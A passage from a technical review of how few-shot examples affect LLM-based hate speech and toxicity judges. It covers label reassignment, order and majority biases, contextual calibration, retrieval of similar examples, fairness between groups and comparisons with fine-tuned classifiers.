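Examples can raise accuracy without making a model follow the definition more closely. Mishra and colleagues used retrieval to find the labelled texts most similar to the one being judged, and put 8 to 20 of them in the prompt. They compared the model with a nearest-neighbour vote, which takes the most common label among the same retrieved examples without using a language model. The table gives weighted F1 on the test texts.

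| Texts and model | Definitions only | Definitions and retrieved examples | Nearest-neighbour vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protests, Mistral 7B | 0.658 | 0.677 | 0.649 |
| Protests, Llama 70B | 0.652 | 0.639 | 0.649 |
| Violence, Mistral 7B | 0.548 | 0.774 | 0.760 |
| Violence, Llama 70B | 0.704 | 0.806 | 0.760 |
| Manifestos, Mistral 7B | 0.404 | 0.551 | 0.515 |
| Manifestos, Llama 70B | 0.485 | 0.570 | 0.515 |

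The vote alone achieved 93% of the improvement that retrieved examples brought to Mistral on the violence reports, and 75% on the manifestos. Similar texts usually have the same label, so the retrieved labels already contain much of the answer. Similarity mattered, since random examples did worse than retrieved ones in every comparison. Retrieving a fixed number of examples from each category also did worse on the violence reports and manifestos, even when the total number was the same.

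Mistral was most useful when the neighbours had different labels. In the quarter of manifesto sentences where the two leading labels had the most similar support, Mistral was right 47.6% of the time and the neighbours' vote 28.9%. When all the neighbours had the same label, the vote was right 93.8% of the time and Mistral 83.1%, so Mistral sometimes gave a wrong label when the unanimous vote was correct.

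Definitions added little when the prompt already contained retrieved examples. With examples but no definitions, Mistral scored 0.710 on protests, 0.778 on violence and 0.555 on manifestos, all slightly higher than with both.

### Definitions against examples

Mishra and colleagues tested whether a model follows the definitions or the retrieved examples when the two conflict. They reassigned the labels in the definitions, the examples, or both, and left the example texts unchanged. These are Mistral's weighted F1 scores, averaged over five reassignments in which every category received a different label.

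| Definitions | Example labels | Counted as correct | Protests | Violence | Manifestos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Original label | 0.677 | 0.774 | 0.551 |
| Original | Reassigned | Original label | 0.451 | 0.119 | 0.263 |
| Reassigned | Original | Reassigned label | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.021 |
| Reassigned | Reassigned | Reassigned label | 0.497 | 0.704 | 0.485 |

In the third row, the definitions conflict with the examples and familiar names, and the judgments almost entirely followed the examples and names. In the second row, the names and definitions together somewhat counteracted the relabelled examples on protests, but hardly at all on violence.

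Mishra and colleagues conclude from the last row that examples matching the new definitions greatly increase adherence to the new scheme. The examples alone could have produced the whole increase. A nearest-neighbour vote over the examples doesn't use the definitions, and relabelling doesn't change its score because the new labels replace the old ones consistently. It would score 0.649, 0.760 and 0.515 here, higher than Mistral on all three datasets.

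Definitions have more influence when the model is larger and the examples conflict less with them. In another version of the experiment, Mishra and colleagues swapped only two labels in the examples, such as assassination and terrorism, and counted how many verdicts moved from one to the other. With relabelled examples and no codebook, Llama 70B switched 71% of the relevant verdicts on manifestos, 69% on protests and 89% on violence. Adding the original codebook to the prompt lowered these rates to 9%, 20% and 79%. Only the codebook prompt listed the label names, so the names may explain part of the drop.

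The reverse conflict, in which two definitions are swapped and the examples stay the same, shows that category names can matter too. When Mishra and colleagues replaced the names with neutral identifiers, Mistral's agreement with the swapped definitions rose from 0.221 to 0.480 on protests. On violence it rose only from 0.370 to 0.400, so the example labels were probably the main obstacle there. A policy rewrite should therefore include relabeling the examples in the prompt, because old labels can lead the model to keep applying the old policy.

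## Difficulty, balance and order in a fixed set of examples

When Mishra and colleagues relabelled the examples in a prompt, the verdicts mostly followed the new labels. Even when the labels are correct, verdicts can change with the choice of examples, the number with each label and their order. Many judging prompts use one fixed set of examples for every text, so an unlucky set can skew all the verdicts in the same direction.

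### The most frequent and the most recent label

In an early study, *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a small version of GPT-3 four film reviews labelled positive or negative and had it label others. They tried every order of the four. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. With just two examples, accuracy was 88.5% when the negative review came first and 51.3% when the positive one did.

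Zhao and colleagues traced much of this to two biases. Majority-label bias is a tendency to give the most frequent label among the examples, and recency bias is a tendency to give the label that appears near the end of the prompt. Recency bias can be the stronger one. After three positive examples followed by one negative, nearly 90% of the model's answers were negative. They also found a bias toward common words. On a balanced set of encyclopedia topics, GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

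When a prompt has the same number of examples for each label, no label is in the majority. This matters for hate speech because a few randomly chosen posts may not include any hateful ones. Szczęsny, Markiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging positional bias of LLM in-context learning*, compared random and balanced examples on four datasets, none about hate speech, and repeated every run with ten random draws. In a dataset of emotions in tweets, the rarest label was optimism, at 9%.

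| Model | F1 for optimism, random examples | Balanced, random order | Balanced, optimism last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.568 | 0.618 | 0.633 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.439 | 0.497 | 0.505 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.619 | 0.628 | 0.637 |

Balancing helped all three models, though the largest model gained only about one point. Putting the rare label last helped a little more, which is consistent with recency bias. Across all four datasets and all labels, however, order changed no model's average by more than 2.7 points.

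### Calibration with an empty input

Zhao and colleagues noticed that the biases often shift all of a model's probabilities in one direction without destroying the information in them. With one of their prompts, GPT-3 gave nearly every review a high probability of being positive. Raising the threshold for labeling a review positive from 0.5 to 0.68 would have made GPT-3 94% accurate.

Contextual calibration estimates that shift without any labelled texts. The user keeps the prompt and its examples but replaces the text to judge with something empty, such as "N/A". Any lean in the answer must then come from the prompt or the model. The method divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

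new P(*y*) = [P(*y* | text) / P(*y* | empty)] / sum of the same ratio over all labels.

Suppose a judge gives the empty input a probability of 0.7 for "toxic" and 0.3 for "not toxic", and gives a real comment 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing each of the comment's probabilities by the empty input's gives 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.857 and 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.333. When these are rescaled to sum to 1, the probability of "toxic" is 0.857 / 2.190, or about 0.39, so the verdict changes from "toxic" to "not toxic". With two labels, this is the same as moving the threshold for "toxic" from 0.5 to the empty input's probability of 0.7.

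With four film reviews as examples, calibration raised the small GPT-3's average accuracy from 59.1% to 79.9%. The largest GPT-3's accuracy rose only from 93.6% to 94.3%, but its standard deviation across sets of examples fell from 3.3 points to 1.0. The gain also depended on the empty input. In a test with one example, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with the word "the" as the empty input, and 79.3% with a string of random letters. Zhao and colleagues therefore averaged over three different empty inputs.

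The method assumes that a model should give each label equal probability when the input is empty. That is reasonable for film reviews, but an empty comment is harmless, so a good toxicity judge should favour "not toxic". If it gave the empty input a 0.1 probability of being toxic, calibration would lower the threshold to 0.1 and could cause many false alarms. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

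*Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) describes two later methods that changed the point of reference. Domain-context calibration uses random strings from the same kind of text, and batch calibration uses a batch of real, unlabelled texts.

### Good orders and bad orders

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, asked whether some orders are good in general. They tried all 24 possible orders of four examples on models ranging from the smallest GPT-2, with about 0.1 billion weights, to the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion. On film reviews, some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. The largest GPT-3's accuracy varied little with order on film reviews, but still varied considerably when the task was to separate subjective sentences from objective ones.

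An order of examples that worked well for one model often worked badly for another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next size down. Lu and colleagues ranked the 24 orders by accuracy for two sizes of GPT-3 and found almost no correlation between the rankings (0.05). No pattern of labels, such as alternating positive and negative, worked well across models. Calibration raised accuracy, but the differences between orders remained large.

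Most bad orders made the model give one label far too often. Lu and colleagues used this to find better orders without labelled test data. They had the model write new texts in the style of the examples, labelled those texts under each order, and calculated the entropy of the labels:

entropy = −Σ *p*(*y*) ln *p*(*y*),

where *p*(*y*) is the share of texts given label *y*. An even split between two labels has an entropy of 0.69, and a 95–5 split has 0.20. Keeping the four orders with the highest entropy improved results by an average of 13% in relative terms over eleven datasets. An even split is a sensible target for texts modelled on a varied set of examples. It would be a bad target for real posts if only one in twenty is hateful.

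Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, found similar failures in newer models. They tested five models with 8 or 9 billion weights. Two, Llama 3 and Qwen3.5, generate text from left to right. The other three are diffusion models, which start from blanks and fill them in over several passes. Every prompt in the main comparison had the same number of examples for each label. Guo and Yuan use the term "label collapse" for cases where a model gives nearly the same answer whatever the text.

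One of the diffusion models, iLLaDA, had to label texts "clean" or "toxic" after seeing eight examples. The correct label was "clean" for half of the texts. The model answered "clean" for 43% of all texts when the examples alternated between the labels, 18% when they were shuffled, and 20% and 1% in two arrangements that grouped the examples by label.

In other cases, no arrangement of the examples made up for a poor choice of label names. When the labels were "safe" and "unsafe", Qwen3.5 answered "unsafe" at least 97% of the time in every arrangement with four or more examples. With "clean" and "toxic" and eight alternating examples, the same model split its answers almost evenly between the two labels.

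The two biases from 2021 also don't reliably predict the direction of these errors. In several of the alternating prompts, adding one more example of a label at the end made that label less frequent in the output, the opposite of what either bias predicts.

Guo and Yuan then applied the corrections to 45 collapsed cases. Contextual calibration restored a balanced set of answers in 16 of them. Batch calibration did so in all 45 and restored accuracy in 36. In the other nine, the model's probabilities no longer contained usable information about the texts. Batch calibration had an advantage here because it assumes an even split, which the test texts had. On a stream of mostly harmless posts, it would tend to flag too many.

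### Examples chosen by rater disagreement

Besides balance and order, a prompt writer has to decide which texts to use as examples. Clear cases might show the model what the label means, and hard ones where its boundary lies. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco (2025) tested this on toxic language, measuring a text's difficulty by how much human raters disagreed about it.

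They used a program called MACE, which takes all the raters' labels and estimates how reliable each rater is. A dissenting label from a rater who often seems to guess then counts for less than one from a careful rater. If MACE gives a text the probability *p* of being, say, sexist, its disagreement score is

*H* = −[*p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)].

This is the same entropy formula applied to one text. The score is 0.69 when both labels are equally likely, 0.33 when one has a probability of 90%, and 0.06 when one has a probability of 99%.

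For each dataset, Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco chose three sets of 20 examples, ten per label. The "difficult" examples had the highest scores for their label, the "ambiguous" ones had scores around the median, and the third set was chosen at random. Each set appeared in two orders, one with the ten harmless texts before the ten harmful ones and one shuffled. A seventh prompt had no examples. None of the prompts included a definition; they only asked whether the text contained, for example, sexism.

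The word "ambiguous" is misleading for four of the five datasets, where it mostly means typical. The median score over all the training texts in those four was between 0.001 and 0.074, so the more likely label had a probability of about 99% or more. For sexism, the median was 0.651, which corresponds to a probability of only about 64%. Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco calculated a separate median for each label, however, and harmful texts tended to have higher scores, so some of the harmful examples may have been less clear.

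The experiments covered three sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. The table shows the macro-F1 of the model that did best on each dataset.

| Texts and model | No examples | Ambiguous, grouped / shuffled | Difficult, grouped / shuffled | Random, grouped / shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism on Reddit and Gab, Llama 3 70B | 0.672 | 0.719 / 0.752 | 0.714 / 0.708 | 0.703 / 0.729 |
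| Hate speech in Brexit tweets, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.596 | 0.736 / 0.723 | 0.812 / 0.757 | 0.771 / 0.675 |
| Hate speech on Gab, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.646 | 0.686 / 0.668 | 0.681 / 0.679 | 0.713 / 0.711 |
| Offensive tweets on three topics, Llama 3 70B | 0.747 | 0.761 / 0.717 | 0.716 / 0.719 | 0.700 / 0.692 |
| Offensive posts (Social Bias Frames), Llama 3 70B | 0.781 | 0.803 / 0.791 | 0.771 / 0.779 | 0.787 / 0.785 |

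Shuffling the ambiguous examples raised the score by 3.3 points on sexism but lowered it by 4.4 points on the offensive tweets. On the Gab posts, order made almost no difference with random examples, which did better than either kind of example chosen by disagreement.

Even for Gab, this is true only of some models. With random examples, Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.575 when they were grouped and 0.670 when shuffled. Shuffling lowered scores most on the offensive tweets, where Llama 3 8B dropped from 0.690 to 0.546 with ambiguous examples, slightly below its score with no examples. Averaged over the datasets, both 3B models did better with shuffled examples, and Llama 3 8B did better with grouped ones. Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco suggest that the best order depends on model size, but this needs further testing because the evidence comes from only two model families and one shuffle per dataset.

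Averaged across all conditions, macro-F1 was 0.572 without examples, 0.674 with random or difficult examples and 0.680 with ambiguous ones. Adding examples therefore raised the score by about ten points, and choosing them by disagreement added about half a point. Part of that half point may come from an error in the published table, which gives Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B the same macro-F1 and the same F1 on sexist posts for random, grouped examples on sexism. Identical scores are unlikely on 4,000 test posts, and the 7B model's score is far below its other few-shot scores for that dataset.

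Some of the ten points also reflect better answer formatting rather than better recognition of toxicity. The examples mainly showed Qwen 2.5 72B how to format its answer. Without them, it failed to give a usable answer for 4,069 of the 4,691 posts from Social Bias Frames. Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco counted missing answers as "harmless", which produced a macro-F1 of 0.350. With examples, at most 53 answers were missing, and the score rose to between 0.771 and 0.801.

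Llama 3 70B rarely failed to answer, so its results are a better test of whether examples improve the judgments themselves. It scored lower with examples than without them in 11 of 30 comparisons, including five of the six on offensive tweets. This contradicts the paper's statement that few-shot prompting was consistently better.

### Comparison with fine-tuned classifiers

Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco also fine-tuned HateBERT, the small classifier that Hartvigsen and colleagues had trained on ToxiGen, on each dataset's training texts.

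| Texts | Training texts | Fine-tuned HateBERT | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 14,000 | 0.831 | 0.752 |
| Brexit tweets | 784 | 0.659 | 0.812 |
| Gab | 22,036 | 0.631 | 0.713 |
| Offensive tweets | 6,592 | 0.766 | 0.761 |
| Social Bias Frames | 35,424 | 0.846 | 0.803 |

HateBERT did better on three of the five datasets, one of them by only half a point. The comparison favours the prompted models, because the last column shows their best score from 42 combinations of model and prompt, chosen on the test texts, while HateBERT was a single model. The prompted models' clearest win was on the Brexit tweets, where HateBERT was trained on fewer than 800 texts. The Brexit test set has only 168 tweets, 18 of them hateful, so a few different verdicts could change the score considerably.

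Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco recommend fine-tuning a small classifier when enough labelled data is available, partly because it is cheaper and faster to run. This is good advice when the definition is stable, but a platform that often changes its definition would have to relabel data and retrain the classifier each time.

### Order compared with selection

Comparing one grouped prompt with one shuffled prompt can't show how much order matters in general. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this more systematically. For each task, they drew ten sets of examples, put each set in ten different orders, and measured the accuracy of all 100 combinations on the same 500 test texts.

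To make an order comparable across sets, they first sorted every set by label and then alphabetically. "Order 3" is one rearrangement of that sorted list. The classification prompts always had two examples per label, so order 3 produces the same sequence of labels in every set, with different texts.

If *a*(*i*, *j*) is the accuracy with set *i* in order *j*, then

order sensitivity = average over sets *i* of the standard deviation of *a*(*i*, 1), …, *a*(*i*, 10)

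selection sensitivity = average over orders *j* of the standard deviation of *a*(1, *j*), …, *a*(10, *j*).

Averaged over 15 models, rearranging a fixed set of examples changed accuracy by about 2.0 percentage points (order sensitivity 0.0197), and replacing the examples changed it by about 2.3 (selection sensitivity 0.0225).

| Model | Order sensitivity | Selection sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.0223 | 0.0245 |
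| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.0119 | 0.0155 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.0204 | 0.0209 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0115 | 0.0145 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.0184 | 0.0200 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0277 | 0.0393 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.0234 | 0.0198 |

Larger models usually gave more stable results. Llama 3 8B was an exception, mostly because its results on one dataset of encyclopedia topics were very unstable. GPT-5 nano, the only commercial model in the study, was about as sensitive to order as the smallest Qwen model. Size had no consistent effect on whether order or selection mattered more.

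Selection sensitivity was only 9% higher than order sensitivity in classification, but 46% higher in generation. A plausible reason is that reordering the examples in a classification prompt also changes which label comes last, while the generation prompts had no fixed labels. The generation tasks were mathematics problems and similar questions, so the result can't be applied directly to prompts for writing biased text.

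Both measures include the variation that comes from particular combinations of set and order, so the near-tie between them doesn't mean that order and selection have equally large effects of their own. Suppose that no order and no set is better than the others on average, but each set has its own best order. Accuracy would then vary just as much along the rows of the grid as down the columns, and the two measures would be equal.

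Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, took more trouble to separate such influences and found a smaller role for order. They vary one factor while holding the others fixed, repeat this for many settings of the others, and calculate

importance = (deviation due to the factor − deviation due to all other factors) / total deviation.

A factor scores above zero only if it causes more variation than everything else combined, including the choice of examples and the split into training and test texts. The order of examples scored an average of −0.28 on tasks with two labels and 0.16 on tasks with more. The choice of examples averaged 0.25 over all the tasks.

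Order can still have an effect when its score is negative. On film reviews, reordering the examples produced a standard deviation of 0.9 points in Flan-T5's macro-F1, compared with 2.1 for choosing different examples. For Zephyr 7B, the figures were 0.5 and 0.7. Order also became important in many cases when the prompt had a minimal format with little explanation of the task.

The number of labels may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Li and colleagues' classification tasks had between four and 14 labels, whereas most hate speech judges choose between two. Pecher and colleagues' result is more relevant to those judges, so a team with limited time should probably test different examples before testing different orders.

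The large gaps that Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco found do not contradict this, because one of their two orders, with all the harmless examples first, is extreme. Ten harmless and ten harmful examples can form 184,756 label sequences, and only one has that order. An average over random shuffles therefore gives little information about it. However, people often write examples in that order by hand, so it is worth testing against a few shuffled versions.

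Evidence is mixed on whether adding examples makes their order less important. Zhao and colleagues and Lu and colleagues found that accuracy could still vary widely with more examples, and Pecher and colleagues found no consistent effect on the importance of order. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) compared five random orders and found that order mattered little in classification with many examples, but mattered more in reasoning tasks as the number of examples grew. Order also had little effect in some classification setups in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026), where the standard deviation of the loss (a measure of prediction error) across orders was only about 11% of the average loss. The choice of each example does seem to matter less when there are more of them. For Zephyr on film reviews, the importance score for this choice fell from 0.39 with two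 examples per label to 0.02 with ten.

### How many sets and orders to test

Anyone comparing two ways of choosing examples needs to know how large a difference luck could produce. Li and colleagues' figures allow a rough calculation. If a study tests *S* sets per method and *O* orders of each set, two equally good methods will differ by less than the following margin about 95% of the time:

margin = 1.96 × √[2 × (0.0225² / *S* + 0.0197² / (*S* × *O*))].

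| Runs for each method | Margin |
|---|---|
| One set, one order | 8.3 points |
| One set, 100 orders | 6.3 points |
| Five sets, 24 orders each | 2.8 points |
| Ten sets, ten orders each | 2.0 points |
| 100 sets, one order each | 0.8 points |

The margins are slightly too wide, because the two deviations overlap, but the pattern is clear. Testing many orders of one set can't correct for an unrepresentative set. With 100 runs, drawing a new set and a new random order each time gives the most precise average. A grid of ten sets and ten orders is less precise but shows how much of the variation comes from the sets and how much from the orders. Lu and colleagues used five sets in 24 orders for most of their models. Pecher and colleagues found that their results became stable with ten settings of the factor under study, each tested against 20 settings of the other factors.

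A study should also be large enough to detect a gain. It needs about 15.7 × σ² / *d*² sets per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of *d*, where σ is the standard deviation between single runs. Li and colleagues' figures imply a σ of about 3 points, so detecting a 3-point gain requires 16 sets per method and a 1-point gain about 140.

Hate speech may require more sets of examples. Chiu and colleagues found that GPT-3's accuracy varied by 19 points over ten sets, which suggests a standard deviation of about 6 points. Detecting a 3-point gain would then take more than 60 sets. Newer models can vary as much on fine distinctions. In *SMARTER* (2025), GPT-5 sorted implicit hate into six kinds, with 16 examples of each, and its scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.51 over only three random seeds. GPT-4.1's scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.67 on the simpler task of separating explicit hate, implicit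 hate and harmless posts.

Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco's score of 0.752 for Llama 3 70B on sexism is weak evidence that using ambiguous examples or shuffling the examples helps. It is the best of six few-shot scores, 3.1 points above their average. If the six prompts were equally good and their scores varied only as much as those of Li and colleagues' reordered prompts, the best would be about 2.5 points above the average by chance. The evidence that examples helped with sexism at all is stronger, since all six scores were above the 0.672 that the model reached without examples.

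Comparing two ways of ordering examples takes fewer runs than comparing two ways of choosing them, because a study can test both orderings on the same sets, so differences between sets largely cancel out. A shuffled condition still needs several shuffles per set, or the result may depend on one unusually good order.

A moderation team that only wants a prompt that works can search for a good order of examples. Li and colleagues tried up to 128 orders on labelled development texts and tested the best one on separate texts. In classification, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach over 98% of the accuracy of the best order they could have picked using the test labels, and using more than about 250 development texts helped little. But when they moved the best orders between two sets of mathematics problems, those orders did no better than an average random order. Since good orders also failed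 to carry over between models in Lu and colleagues' tests, the team would have to repeat the search whenever it changes the model or the kind of text it moderates.

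## Examples retrieved for each text

Choosing a fixed set of examples by rater disagreement barely improved on choosing it at random. Retrieval instead picks new examples for each text, which helped far more in some experiments but hardly at all in others.

### How retrieval works

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a bank of labelled texts, usually a dataset's training texts.
2. Measure how similar each text in the bank is to the new text.
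3. Take the most similar ones, often four to ten.
4. Build a prompt from those examples, their labels and the new text, and ask for a verdict.

Each text gets a prompt with its own examples. Some researchers choose the nearest texts regardless of their labels, while others choose equal numbers of the nearest hateful and harmless texts.

Two common ways to measure similarity are word overlap and embeddings. Word-overlap search, usually with the BM25 formula, scores the words that two texts share and gives rare words more weight. Embedding search uses a sentence encoder to turn each text into a vector, then ranks the examples in the bank by the cosine between their vectors and the input's. For the input "they should all go back where they came from", word-overlap search might find a harmless post about someone's parents going back where they came from, while embedding search might find "time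 to send these people home", which is similar in meaning but shares almost no words with the input.

The evidence doesn't clearly favour retrieving examples by embedding search over word overlap. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, argue that particular words matter a lot in hate speech. In their test, BM25, a word-overlap method, gave a macro-F1 of 73.8, compared with 72.3 for an embedding search. Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, tried both approaches on German tweets. Two of their four models did best with embeddings and two with word overlap, and the choice made little difference on average.

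### Selective retrieval for implicit hate

Models that detect implicit hate often flag harmless posts on the same subjects. Choosing examples by word overlap can make this worse by matching posts on their most toxic words. Kim and Lee therefore tried putting examples about the same target group first, so that the model could compare posts about one group.

Qwen 2.5 7B identifies the target group when the dataset doesn't. The prompt then includes examples about exactly that group, followed by examples about similar groups, and BM25 selects the rest. For a post about "white Jews", one of the eight examples was about white Jews, two were about Jews, and BM25 selected the other five.

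Examples chosen this way can be quite unlike the new post in other respects. The final method, ARIIHA, replaces them with ordinary BM25 examples if two conditions both hold:

- The BM25 similarity of the group-based examples is at or below a threshold. A threshold of 10 worked best, out of a range from 0 to 150.
- The model's explanation of its verdict relies only on a quoted phrase of one to three words, which Kim and Lee call a shortcut.

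They measure over-flagging, or "over-sensitivity", as recall minus precision for the hate label. Recall divided by precision equals the number of flagged posts divided by the number of hateful ones, so the difference is positive when a judge flags more posts than are hateful. It doesn't measure whether the judge flags the right posts, so a judge with 10% recall and 10% precision would have a perfect score of zero.

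| Examples in the prompt | Macro-F1 | Precision | Recall | Over-flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 | 58.4 | 76.0 | 17.6 |
| Eight random | 70.5 | 59.7 | 75.7 | 16.0 |
| Eight by BM25 | 73.8 | 64.7 | 74.7 | 10.0 |
| Eight, same group first | 73.4 | 64.6 | 73.4 | 8.9 |
| Eight, ARIIHA | 76.8 | 68.3 | 77.7 | 9.4 |

Random examples added less than a point. Without examples, the model flagged 30% more posts than were hateful. Ordinary BM25 retrieval reduced this excess to 16%, and ARIIHA reduced it to 14%. ARIIHA's precision and recall were each about three points higher than BM25's.

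Those points depend on combining the two conditions. Macro-F1 was 73.9 with only the similarity threshold and 73.8 with only the shortcut check, hardly above the 73.4 with neither. This odd pattern comes from one model on one dataset, so it needs repeating elsewhere. The abstract's claim to outperform the state of the art also needs qualifying, because two of the three fine-tuned models in the paper's comparison had a higher F1 for hate than ARIIHA, and all three had higher accuracy.

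### Definitions next to similar examples

A definition may add little to a prompt that already shows how people labelled similar posts. *Tailoring In-Context Learning Techniques for Definition-Based Hate Speech Detection* (Bateni, 2026) tested this on HateCheck by crossing three definition settings with four prompting strategies. It is a bachelor's thesis from TU Delft, with one run per setting on models of only 2 to 3 billion parameters, but few other experiments vary both the definition and the prompting strategy.

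The prompts had either no definition, the definition by HateCheck's creators, or a structured version that listed target groups, kinds of negative reference and possible consequences. Few-shot prompts had four hateful and four harmless examples in alternating order. The "diverse" examples came from sorting the texts into clusters and taking the most central text of each. The table gives macro-F1 for Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, in that order.

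| Examples | No definition | Creators' definition | Structured definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 / 83.1 / 80.2 | 82.5 / 83.1 / 80.0 | 82.0 / 80.9 / 79.2 |
| Random | 77.8 / 83.8 / 84.0 | 78.5 / 82.8 / 82.9 | 77.6 / 83.2 / 82.1 |
| Diverse | 80.9 / 84.0 / 83.9 | 80.0 / 83.5 / 82.0 | 78.7 / 83.4 / 80.9 |
| Most similar | 87.7 / 91.2 / 94.3 | 84.1 / 91.0 / 93.3 | 83.6 / 90.7 / 93.8 |

When the prompt included similar examples, adding a definition lowered the score in all six comparisons, by 0.2 to 4.1 points. Three of the drops were statistically significant. Only Gemma, the smallest model, clearly gained from a definition, and only when the prompt had no examples.

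The scores in the bottom row are almost certainly higher than they would be on real posts. HateCheck's sentences come from templates filled in with different groups. Bateni retrieved examples from these same test sentences, leaving out only the one being judged. For "I hate women", the nearest hateful example was "I despise women".

Definitions helped more when models had to apply a legal standard. Gnadt and colleagues had models decide whether each of 3,263 German tweets was punishable as insult or defamation (13% were). Macro-F1 averaged 0.534 when the prompt gave only the numbers and titles of the relevant criminal code sections, and 0.592 when it took the model through six legal questions one at a time. Both averages include prompts with and without examples. Models probably start with a better concept of hate speech than of German defamation law, so a definition of the latter adds more.

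But retrieval barely beat random examples on these tweets. For the best model, Gemma 4 26B, a fixed set of eight examples found by random search scored 0.754, compared with 0.733 for the best retrieval method.

### Fairness between groups

A selection method can raise the average score while helping some groups more than others. Aguirre, Sasse and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models*, compared five ways of choosing ten examples, and a prompt with none, on twelve models. One of their three tasks was to find toxic posts in HateXplain, where the groups are the races that the posts target. Their measure is

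fairness = 1 − largest gap in recall between two groups.

If a judge catches 90% of the toxic posts about one group and 70% of those about another, its fairness is at most 0.80, shown as 80 in the table. A useless judge can score 100 if it performs equally badly for every group, as one model did. Random guessing would have a macro-F1 of 45.2, and only four of the twelve models stayed above that with every selection method. The last two columns show averages for those four models.

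| Examples | Macro-F1, all 12 | Fairness, all 12 | Macro-F1, best 4 | Fairness, best 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 86.6 | 62.4 | 83.7 |
| Random | 49.6 | 78.9 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Most similar | 52.1 | 77.5 | 66.9 | 75.7 |
| Diverse | 46.3 | 77.3 | 65.4 | 70.8 |
| Same group as the text | 49.2 | 80.0 | 65.2 | 85.1 |
| Mix representing all groups | 50.6 | 82.2 | 66.9 | 80.6 |

In Aguirre and colleagues' table of hate speech results, similar examples were no more accurate than random ones and slightly less fair across the four usable models, while same-group examples were the fairest. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that similar examples offer the best trade-off and that same-group examples do badly. Much of the advantage of same-group examples comes from one model, Llama 2 13B chat, whose fairness ranged from 49.2 with diverse examples to 93.3 with same-group ones. On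 the other two tasks, judging occupations from biographies and sentiment in tweets, the methods ranked differently again. The paper's broader conclusion that no method is best everywhere is well supported.

These models are old, and later research on choosing examples for fairness has mostly used other kinds of data. *SMITE* (2025) proposes a step-by-step search for examples that are good for both the accuracy and fairness of predictions from tables. *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection* (2025) found that random, similarity-based and cluster-based selection all had fairness problems in medical image analysis. The most useful later evidence on judging biased text comes from a benchmark that also compares prompting with fine-tuning.

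### Retrieval compared with fine-tuning

A team with thousands of labelled texts could retrieve examples from them or use them to train a classifier. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared both approaches using the same 46,781 texts from twelve datasets, about 70% of them biased. A judge had to identify which of nine categories, such as race, religion and age, the bias in each text targeted. The prompts contained a written policy for each category. To prevent the near-copy problem, the researchers removed 3,657 test texts that closely resembled training texts.

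| Judge | F1, biased or not | Unbiased texts flagged | Biased texts missed | All targets right | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, no examples | 83.4 | 52.7% | 15.3% | 27.5% | 545 ms |
| Llama 3.1 70B, ten random | 84.0 | 51.1% | 14.7% | 28.9% | not given |
| Llama 3.1 70B, ten retrieved | 88.8 | 55.7% | 4.6% | 64.8% | 591 ms |
| GLM-4 9B, ten retrieved | 87.0 | 77.5% | 2.3% | 78.2% | 385 ms |
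| RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned | 90.8 | 29.9% | 8.2% | 82.3% | 13 ms |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL, fine-tuned | 93.8 | 22.5% | 4.7% | 83.4% | 102 ms |

Flagging every text as biased would give an F1 of about 82, so the prompted models' scores in the first column are much less impressive than they look. Retrieval made Llama miss far fewer biased texts but flag slightly more of the unbiased ones.

The main improvement was in naming the targets, and some of it probably comes from labelling conventions. This benchmark counts bias against Jewish people as both racial and religious, and bias against Arabs as racial only. The policies for race and religion don't mention this, but a few similar examples make it clear.

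Retrieval also usually reduced differences between groups. The largest gap in the share of missed texts between any two of the nine categories fell from 43 to 27 percentage points for Llama 70B and from 37 to 20 for Qwen 2.5 72B, but rose from 51 to 76 for Llama Guard 3. The smallest gap for a fine-tuned model was 19 points.

Fine-tuned models had trouble with texts biased against two categories at once. With ten examples in its prompt, Llama 70B's miss rate for texts aimed at both gender and race differed by at most 9 percentage points from its rate for texts aimed at only one of them. For fine-tuned models, the difference was at least 25 points, even when training gave extra weight to rare categories.

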